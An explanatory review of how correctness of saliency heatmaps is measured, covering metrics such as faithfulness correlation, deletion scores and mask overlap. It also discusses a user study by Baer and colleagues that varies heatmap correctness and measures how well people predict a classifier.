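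They trained one tree on pictures of circles, squares and crosses on black backgrounds and another on pictures of the same kinds of shapes on textured backgrounds. Each tree predicted a number calculated from how many of each shape the picture contained. They then scored the explanations for 2,000 pictures of each kind with four metrics, expecting 1 for the first three in the table and 0 for infidelity.

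| Metric | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 6.0 | about 86 million |

The faithfulness estimate is a correlation like the first metric, but it alters one region at a time. Region perturbation is the AOPC, the average fall in output when the highest-scored regions are altered first. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that none of the metrics is reliable enough for real use, and they blame the worse results for textured images on out-of-distribution inputs.

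Expecting a perfect score is too strict. The labels never exceed 0.92, so an average fall of 1 would require the tree to give negative outputs for the altered pictures. The impurity weights are also a problem because they describe the training data, not the effect of a pixel in one picture. For example, a tree might check pixel p first and then check pixel q on both branches. If both branches output 1 whenever q is bright, changing p has no effect on a picture with a bright q, even though p may have a large weight. In that case, a low correlation correctly indicates that the weights are a poor measure of each pixel's effect on the picture.

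Out-of-distribution inputs may not be the main cause of the worse results either. A tree's output depends only on the pixels it checks, however strange the others look. But altering one pixel can send the picture down another branch, where the tree checks pixels that the explanation leaves out. The effect of altering several pixels is then not the sum of their separate effects, so for many pictures no list of pixel scores could predict every change in output. On a black background, replacing pixels with black often changes nothing, which avoids the problem. The study is good evidence that a metric's value cannot be read as a degree of correctness, since explanations built in the same way score 0.22 on one metric and 0.79 on another. It is weaker evidence about rankings, because it includes no wrong explanations for comparison.

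*Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, 2021) tested two metrics with a deliberately useless explanation. Average drop is the percentage by which the model's confidence falls when its input is the picture multiplied by the heatmap, with rises counted as zero. Average increase is the percentage of pictures for which confidence rises. The useless heatmap, Fake-CAM, is 1 everywhere except in the top-left pixel, where it is 0, so the model receives almost the whole picture.

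On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, Fake-CAM had the lowest average drop on all six networks tested and the highest average increase on four. With VGG16, its average drop was 0.15%, compared with 26% for the best real method and 66% for Grad-CAM. A heatmap scores better on these metrics if it keeps the evidence, and no worse if it also keeps everything else, much as in the uncontrolled sufficiency test for language models.

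Fake-CAM had by far the worst deletion score on every network. It also had the worst insertion score on five networks, but on VGG16 it scored 35.7, well above Grad-CAM's 19.6. Nearly all of Fake-CAM's pixels have the same attribution value, so this score depends mostly on the order in which the software happens to restore them. The score does not show whether Grad-CAM ranked the pixels badly for this network or insertion penalised it for something else. Fake-CAM's mass accuracy would be at chance level for any mask, because it spreads its attribution evenly.

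Poppi and colleagues propose a score that combines the average drop with two other properties: how little of the picture the heatmap highlights, and how little the heatmap changes when recomputed on the highlighted picture. Fake-CAM scores almost zero because it highlights everything. But the combined score would also penalise a correct heatmap for a network that uses most of the picture.

### Finding out why the measures disagree

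A disagreement between overlap and perturbation does not show which one is wrong, but further tests can narrow down the cause. For example, a heatmap might have a good perturbation score and poor overlap because the model uses a feature outside the mask. A researcher can check this by changing only the suspected feature. In the datasets with sine waves of different strength, this would mean making the background of a class 1 series as noisy as in class 0 without changing the sine wave. If the output moves towards class 0, the network uses the background, and a heatmap that marks it is at least partly right.

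With real data, researchers often compare networks trained on differently processed inputs. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* compared networks trained with and without skull-stripping, which removes everything but the brain from a scan. The networks performed better with it, and the paper argues that it steered them towards features such as brain volume. Such a comparison can reveal that a shortcut exists, but determining whether a particular network uses it requires testing that network.

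The same pattern of high mass accuracy and low rank accuracy can arise when the mask is too broad and the model uses only part of the feature, because the marked points would then lie mostly inside the mask. A model that uses an unrelated feature would score low on both measures. The researcher can confirm that the model uses only part of the feature by altering the unmarked part, which should hardly affect the output, and then the marked part, which should lower it. For a level shift, the researcher should lower the middle of the shift and raise it again gradually, to avoid creating new edges.

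If overlap is good and the perturbation score is poor, the perturbation may be misleading. A simple check is to use the mask as a heatmap and run the perturbation test on it, separately for each class. If the mask also scores poorly, the poor scores of other heatmaps are not evidence against them. The researcher still has to show that the model uses the masked feature, and synthetic series allow an unusually clean test of this. Halving a strong feature before standardising turns a class 1 series into an ordinary class 0 series. Cutting a 60-point level shift or sine wave to 30 points does the same in datasets where the classes differ in feature length. If the output switches class after these changes but not after the usual replacements with zeros or noise, the replacements are the problem.

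Halving the feature also changes how much standardising shrinks the background, so a network that relies only on the background would switch class too. To separate the two causes, the researcher can repeat the test while keeping the standardised background unchanged. This makes the series somewhat unusual, but much less so than replacing 60 of its points with zeros.

A good perturbation score can also be misleading, because the heatmap may have found adversarial pixels, as in the picture of the mountain dog. This is a likely explanation if the heatmap's advantage disappears when the researcher uses other reasonable replacements. If the advantage remains and the marked points lie outside the mask, the researcher should look for another feature there.

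Sometimes both scores are right because they measure different properties. For the earlier curve with two identical peaks, a heatmap that marks both has perfect overlap, even though removing the first peak doesn't change the model's output. The researcher can check for this case by removing each peak alone and then both together. If the output falls only when both are removed, either peak is enough to maintain it, and the disagreement between the scores doesn't indicate an error.

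*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* draws a similar distinction for perturbation metrics. Two metrics may disagree because one measures the same quantity less accurately than the other, or because they define faithfulness differently. Better measurement resolves only the first kind of disagreement. For the second, the paper argues that the choice of metric should depend on what the explanation is for.

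Its example is the notice that American lenders must send to rejected loan applicants, which has to give the principal reasons for the decision. Under the official guidance, the lender can choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of either all applicants or those who just passed. The two comparisons can give different reasons without either being a mistake, because an applicant's income may be far below the average of all applicants but close to that of people who just passed.

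## Setting explanation correctness at chosen levels in an experiment

To find out whether more correct explanations help people understand a model, a researcher has to vary correctness while keeping constant anything else that could affect readers, such as how cluttered the explanations look. The researcher must know what score a fully correct explanation gets and be able to make explanations with chosen lower scores. A given score must also represent the same level of correctness for every item in the experiment.

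### Studies that compared existing methods

Most studies relating correctness scores to human performance took heatmaps from existing attribution methods and checked whether people performed better with heatmaps that scored higher. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues recruited 1,150 people for three tasks. In one task, participants learned to predict whether a biased classifier would label a picture "husky" or "wolf". They studied a few pictures with the classifier's output and a heatmap from one of six methods, then predicted its output for new pictures shown without heatmaps. Baer and colleagues, however, describe the participants as predicting from the explanations.

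Grad-CAM helped most with huskies and wolves, raising accuracy by about a third compared with training without heatmaps. No method helped people predict how a network would label two species of fox. Methods with better deletion scores were not more helpful, and the relationship may have been slightly negative. But in the husky task, simpler heatmaps (those whose image files compress better) helped more. Grad-CAM may therefore have done well because its heatmaps are easy to read, and differences in how heatmaps look may have hidden a real effect of correctness.

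*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) had the same problem. Its 166 participants used heatmaps to estimate how often a network classified pictures of a given class correctly. Their estimates were off by an average of 18.1 percentage points with Grad-CAM, 20.3 with Guided Backprop and 21.3 with LIME. Guided Backprop had the best value on four of seven metrics, including a deletion score of 0.07, compared with 0.13 for the other two methods. But Grad-CAM colours broad areas, LIME cuts out patches and Guided Backprop traces edges, so the groups saw very different heatmaps.

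Kares and colleagues also compared heatmaps from the same method, which removes some of these differences. Better deletion scores were associated with better estimates for Guided Backprop and LIME, while better insertion scores were associated with worse estimates for LIME. These results are weak evidence because each method was tested on only 12 classes, and some classes are harder to estimate than others. The statistical model accounted for differences between participants but not between classes, so the results are probably less certain than reported.

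*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* found correlations between −0.12 and 0.22 when it compared three overlap scores with how accurately people judged a classifier's labels. The scores used boxes that people had drawn around the objects as masks, so they measured plausibility. The correlations also cover only pictures that the network had classified correctly, where a heatmap could help only by making people more willing to accept the label. People could also judge the pictures for themselves. In the full ImageNet test, their accuracy was 72.6% with Grad-CAM, 72.4% without a heatmap, and 72.1% with heatmaps that marked the most striking object and ignored the classifier.

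Baer and colleagues identify three experiments that manipulated explanation correctness, using bird identification, architectural styles and logic puzzles. The experiments compared correct explanations with clearly wrong ones, so they can't show how much a partial loss of correctness matters. They also measured how well people performed together with the AI, which depends on trust as well as understanding.

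### Setting the overlap with a mask

Overlap with a ground-truth mask meets the requirements fairly easily if the mask is one continuous stretch. The fully correct heatmap highlights exactly that stretch. Shifting the highlighted window sideways lowers the overlap by a known amount, whatever the underlying curve, without changing the length, colours or smoothness of the highlighting.

Heatmaps with the same score can look different. A heatmap that covers 70% of a 30-point feature could leave out nine scattered points and look patchy, or highlight only the first 21 points and look shorter. The researcher therefore has to choose the kind of error as well as its size.

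Shifting the highlighted window also lowers both correctness and completeness, which Nauta and colleagues treat as separate properties. A nine-point shift leaves out nine points that matter and adds nine that don't. The researcher could lower only completeness by shortening the window, or only correctness by lengthening it, but either change alters how much of the curve is highlighted, which could also affect readers.

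### Why perturbation scores are harder to set

Baer and colleagues rejected perturbation scores mainly because the scores lack a ground truth and are sensitive to settings. They also note that widely used perturbation metrics mix correctness with completeness and compactness (how few features the explanation needs). With a real model and attribution method, the effect on users would also depend on the model's accuracy and the metric's reliability.

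Their reasons can be extended. Their simulated classifier is only a label that they assigned when they generated each curve. If a researcher replaced half of a peak with zeros, the altered curve would have no classifier output, so nobody could compute a perturbation score. The researcher would first have to write a rule that also covers altered curves, and the score would depend on that rule.

Suppose one classifier outputs the share of a 30-point feature that is still present, and another outputs 1 if at least half of it is present and 0 otherwise. Removing a highlighted window that covers 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the feature leaves 0%, 15%, 30% or 45% of it. The first classifier's output falls by 1, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55, which matches the overlap. The second classifier's output falls by 1 every time. Both results are right about the classifier being tested, but the researcher can't distinguish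 the four levels using the second classifier.

The best possible score can also differ between inputs to the same model, as it did for the earlier curves with one and two peaks. Finding it for a new curve could require a huge search, since even 20 stretches can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways. A researcher who knows the mask could use the mask's score as the top value, but then the mask would define full correctness and the perturbation test would only assign it a score.

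A given score also does not mean the same thing for every item. One of the synthetic datasets that Baer and colleagues used to compare the two measures contained sine waves of different strength. For the class with the stronger waves, Occlusion heatmaps had the same average overlap score, 0.68, on both networks, but with zeros as the replacement value, their degradation score was 0.23 on the ResNet and 0.43 on InceptionTime. Baer and colleagues also found scores near zero for one class of engine recordings, so a target score of 0.3 might be easy to reach for one class and very hard for the other.

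Two heatmaps with the same perturbation score can look quite different, because most of these scores depend only on the order of the attributions. For example, five stretches with attributions of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 get the same score as five with 100, 4, 3, 2 and 1, but the first heatmap fades gradually while the second has one bright stretch and is dark elsewhere.

Different orders can also get the same score. Suppose five stretches contribute 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 to an output of 10, and removing a stretch removes its contribution. One heatmap swaps the two most important stretches, so the output falls from 10 to 7, 3, 1, 0 and 0. Another swaps the third and fourth, so the output falls from 10 to 6, 3, 2, 0 and 0. The six outputs average 3.5 for both heatmaps, but only the first would mislead a reader who looks at the brightest stretch to find what mattered most.

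### Searching for heatmaps with a chosen score

A researcher could avoid some of these problems by fixing the classifier, the replacement value and the other settings, and then searching for heatmaps with the desired scores. This is feasible because Møller and colleagues have trained a network to produce heatmaps that score well. To keep the appearance constant, the researcher could limit the search to shifted copies of one window, compute the score at every shift, and choose the shift whose score is closest to the target.

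This gives the researcher control, but only under that protocol. In the linear model f = 3a + b, the order that scored best with zeros as the replacement scored worst with averages. A heatmap chosen as fully correct under one replacement could therefore be the least correct under another, even for the same model.

Heatmaps for different classes may also need different shifts to reach the same score. If the replacement value disrupts one class more than another, the researcher may have to shift the window by five points for a peak and by 12 for a valley. Participants see the curve and the highlighted window, not the score. If they did worse on valleys, the larger shift could be the reason, even though the two groups of heatmaps were supposed to be equally correct.

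The search would still be useful for a narrower question. Many papers report deletion scores, and a researcher may want to know whether explanations with better deletion scores under a common protocol help people predict a model's behavior. The protocol is then part of what the researcher is testing, so the answer would apply to that score rather than to correctness in general. The researcher would need to repeat the experiment with other protocols to see whether the result holds more widely.

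### How the user study made its heatmaps

Baer and colleagues used the overlap with a known region and made each item as follows, using Baer's package to generate the curves.

1. They generated a random walk of 200 time points with a step size of 0.15.
2. They added a peak of height 1 for class A, or a valley of depth 1 for class B, to 30 consecutive points at a random position.
3. They used the class as the simulated classifier's decision.
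4. They started the heatmap with a value of 1 at the 30 points and 0 elsewhere.
5. They shifted this window by 0%, 15%, 30% or 45% of its length, to the left or right at random. This left 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of it on the feature.
6. They chose 30% of the time points at random and changed their heatmap values by a random amount between 0 and 0.8, downwards inside the highlighted window and upwards outside it.
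7. They smoothed the result with a Gaussian filter whose standard deviation was one time point.

Every level used the same noise and smoothing, which made the heatmaps look like the output of a real attribution method. The levels are slightly approximate because windows cover whole points, while 15% of 30 points is 4.5 and 45% is 13.5. A window at the 85% level therefore has to cover 25 or 26 points of the feature. A researcher who copies this design also has to keep the shifted window within the series.

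The curves were hard to classify without the heatmap because a random walk with steps of 0.15 typically drifts by about 0.8 over 30 points, which is nearly the height of the added peak. The feature's position was independent of the class, so it could not be used to infer the answer.

### What the levels would be on other metrics

The four levels describe how much of the highlighted window lies on the feature, so they should not be read as scores on other overlap metrics. For two windows of equal length that share a proportion p, the intersection is p and the union is 2 − p, which gives

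IoU = p / (2 − p).

AUC-PR also has a simple formula for a clean window. The highlighted points come first, with precision p and recall p. All the other points are tied, and selecting them brings the precision down to 0.15, the share of the series that the feature covers. This gives

AUC-PR = p² + 0.15 · (1 − p),

which is then corrected for chance as before.

The noise lowers mass accuracy, because it adds a little attribution to many points outside the window. Before smoothing, the average heatmap value is 0.88 inside the window, where 70% of the points stay at 1 and the rest fall to 0.6 on average. Outside the window it is 0.12. The total attribution is therefore 30 · 0.88 + 170 · 0.12 = 46.8, and

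expected mass accuracy ≈ 30 · (0.88p + 0.12 · (1 − p)) / 46.8.

Only the first column of the table comes from Baer and colleagues. The other values are calculated from their description of the heatmaps.

| Level in the study | IoU, clean window | Corrected AUC-PR, clean window | Mass accuracy, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 85% | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 70% | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
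| 55% | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.34 |

Smoothing lowers the 0.56 to about 0.55, because some attribution spills over the edges of the feature, and hardly changes the other values.

All the metrics rank the levels in the same order, but the values and the gaps between them differ. The fully correct heatmap has a mass accuracy of only about 0.56, even though its window is in exactly the right place. This makes it risky to apply the study's levels to existing attribution methods. For example, LRP's mass accuracy of 0.85 on CLEVR-XAI doesn't mean its heatmaps are at the study's 85% level, since the metric, the noise and the mask size are all different.

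### How well people predicted the classifier

Baer and colleagues recruited 200 people online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and assigned each to one of the four correctness levels. They measured understanding by forward simulation, in which a person predicts the model's output from the input and the explanation. Participants first predicted the class of 20 curves and learned the classifier's decision after each one. They then predicted another 20 without feedback, and the main outcome was their accuracy on these 20. Half of the curves belonged to each class, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

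After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used. Two coders checked whether the descriptions mentioned local peaks or valleys.

| Level | Participants | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 0.237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 0.179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 0.131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 0.125 | 2 |

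Before collecting the data, Baer and colleagues planned five comparisons. For each, they tested whether accuracy was lower at the less correct level and whether they could rule out a drop of 0.10 or more, which is two extra errors in 20 predictions.

| Comparison | Difference in accuracy | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% against 100% | −0.066 | −0.148 to 0.017 | Inconclusive |
| 70% against 100% | −0.146 | −0.222 to −0.070 | Lower |
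| 55% against 100% | −0.165 | −0.240 to −0.090 | Lower |
| 70% against 85% | −0.081 | −0.142 to −0.019 | Lower |
| 55% against 70% | −0.019 | −0.070 to 0.032 | Reduction of 0.10 or more ruled out |

The analysis did not correct for the five comparisons, but the three clear reductions would remain significant after a simple correction. Correctness therefore affected how well people predicted the classifier's output in this task.

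The interval for the difference between 85% and 100% correctness includes both no reduction and a reduction of almost 0.15, so the comparison doesn't show that a small loss of correctness is harmless. With this much variation between participants, a new study would need roughly 125 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.066.

The averages also don't show that participants who saw fully correct heatmaps fell into two clusters, one near chance and one with high accuracy. Of these 51 participants, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves correctly, which has about a 0.6% chance of happening for someone who is guessing. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody got more than 15 right, and the standard deviation of accuracy was close to the 0.11 expected from guessing. Lower correctness thus seems to have reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict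 the classifier, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

Some people predicted the classifier's output well without correctly describing its rule. Of the 23 people who did well with fully correct heatmaps, 12 named the right pattern, 9 named a wrong one and 2 named none. Some may have learned to recognise the right shapes without being able to describe them. Across all four levels, 23 people described only the heatmap and did not mention the curve, so some may have misunderstood what the heatmap was for.

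People's own ratings were a poor substitute for the test. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At the 55% correctness level, 37% still agreed, although average accuracy at that level was close to chance. The ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the heatmaps were fully correct, but most correlations were near zero at the other levels.

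### Is there a threshold?

Baer and colleagues interpret the results as a threshold between 70% and 100% correctness, below which further errors make little difference. The evidence for a threshold is weaker than the evidence that correctness matters. The estimated reductions are similar when correctness falls from 100% to 85% (0.066) and from 85% to 70% (0.081), so the data would also fit a steady decline that stops when people are only guessing.

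The small difference in accuracy between the 70% and 55% levels fits this explanation. Average accuracy at 70% was 0.544, only 0.044 above chance, so a further drop of 0.10 would have required people to do worse than guessing. Ruling out such a drop is therefore weak evidence about whether the difference between the two levels would matter in an easier task, where people at the 70% level could still predict well.

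Equal steps in overlap may also remove unequal amounts of useful information. Suppose the added peak is a triangle, and a reader takes the height of the curve in the middle of the highlighted window, subtracts the average of its heights at the two ends, and predicts a peak if the difference is positive. When the window is in the right place, the peak adds 1 to this difference. At the 85% level it adds 0.55, at 70% only 0.10, and at 55% it subtracts 0.35, because one end of the window is now near the top of the peak.

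The random walk adds a chance difference with a standard deviation of about 0.41, so this reader would be right about 99%, 91%, 60% and 20% of the time at the four levels. The calculation is only an illustration, since real participants use less exact rules and another shape would give different numbers. But it shows how a heatmap that still covers 70% of the feature can be almost useless for telling a peak from a valley. It also suggests that accuracy could fall more between 85% and 70% than between 100% and 85%, even though both shifts are 4.5 points.

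At the 55% level, a reader could learn from the feedback to reverse this rule and be right 80% of the time. Hardly anyone seems to have done so, since nobody at that level had an accuracy above 75%.

### What the design leaves open

This control makes the experiment informative but limits how far its results apply. Baer and colleagues tested only one kind of error, a sideways shift of a single continuous region. Real attribution methods may instead scatter attribution over the whole input or consistently favour certain features, and readers could find these errors easier or harder to notice than a shift of the same size. The classifier's rule was also simpler than those of most real models, although many participants did not learn it.

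The poor performance at 70% and 55% may be due to heatmaps that contained too little useful information or that drew people's attention away from the feature. The study cannot distinguish these explanations because every group saw heatmaps. Adding a group without heatmaps would help. If that group did better than the 55% group, the shifted heatmaps were probably misleading.

The simulated classifier also always followed the true rule for the task, so a heatmap that was correct about the classifier was also correct about what distinguished the classes. When a classifier follows a flawed rule, as the horse classifier did by relying on a source tag, a heatmap can be correct about the classifier but not about what distinguishes the classes. Baer and colleagues suggest varying the correctness of the AI and of the explanation separately, to see whether people notice a flawed rule when the explanation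 shows it accurately.

Forward simulation measures only whether people can predict the classifier's output. They might do this without fully understanding its rule, and the study does not test whether the classifier would help them make better decisions. Baer and colleagues also do not establish whether overlap and perturbation measure the same property, so their results do not show how much a change in a deletion score would matter to a user.
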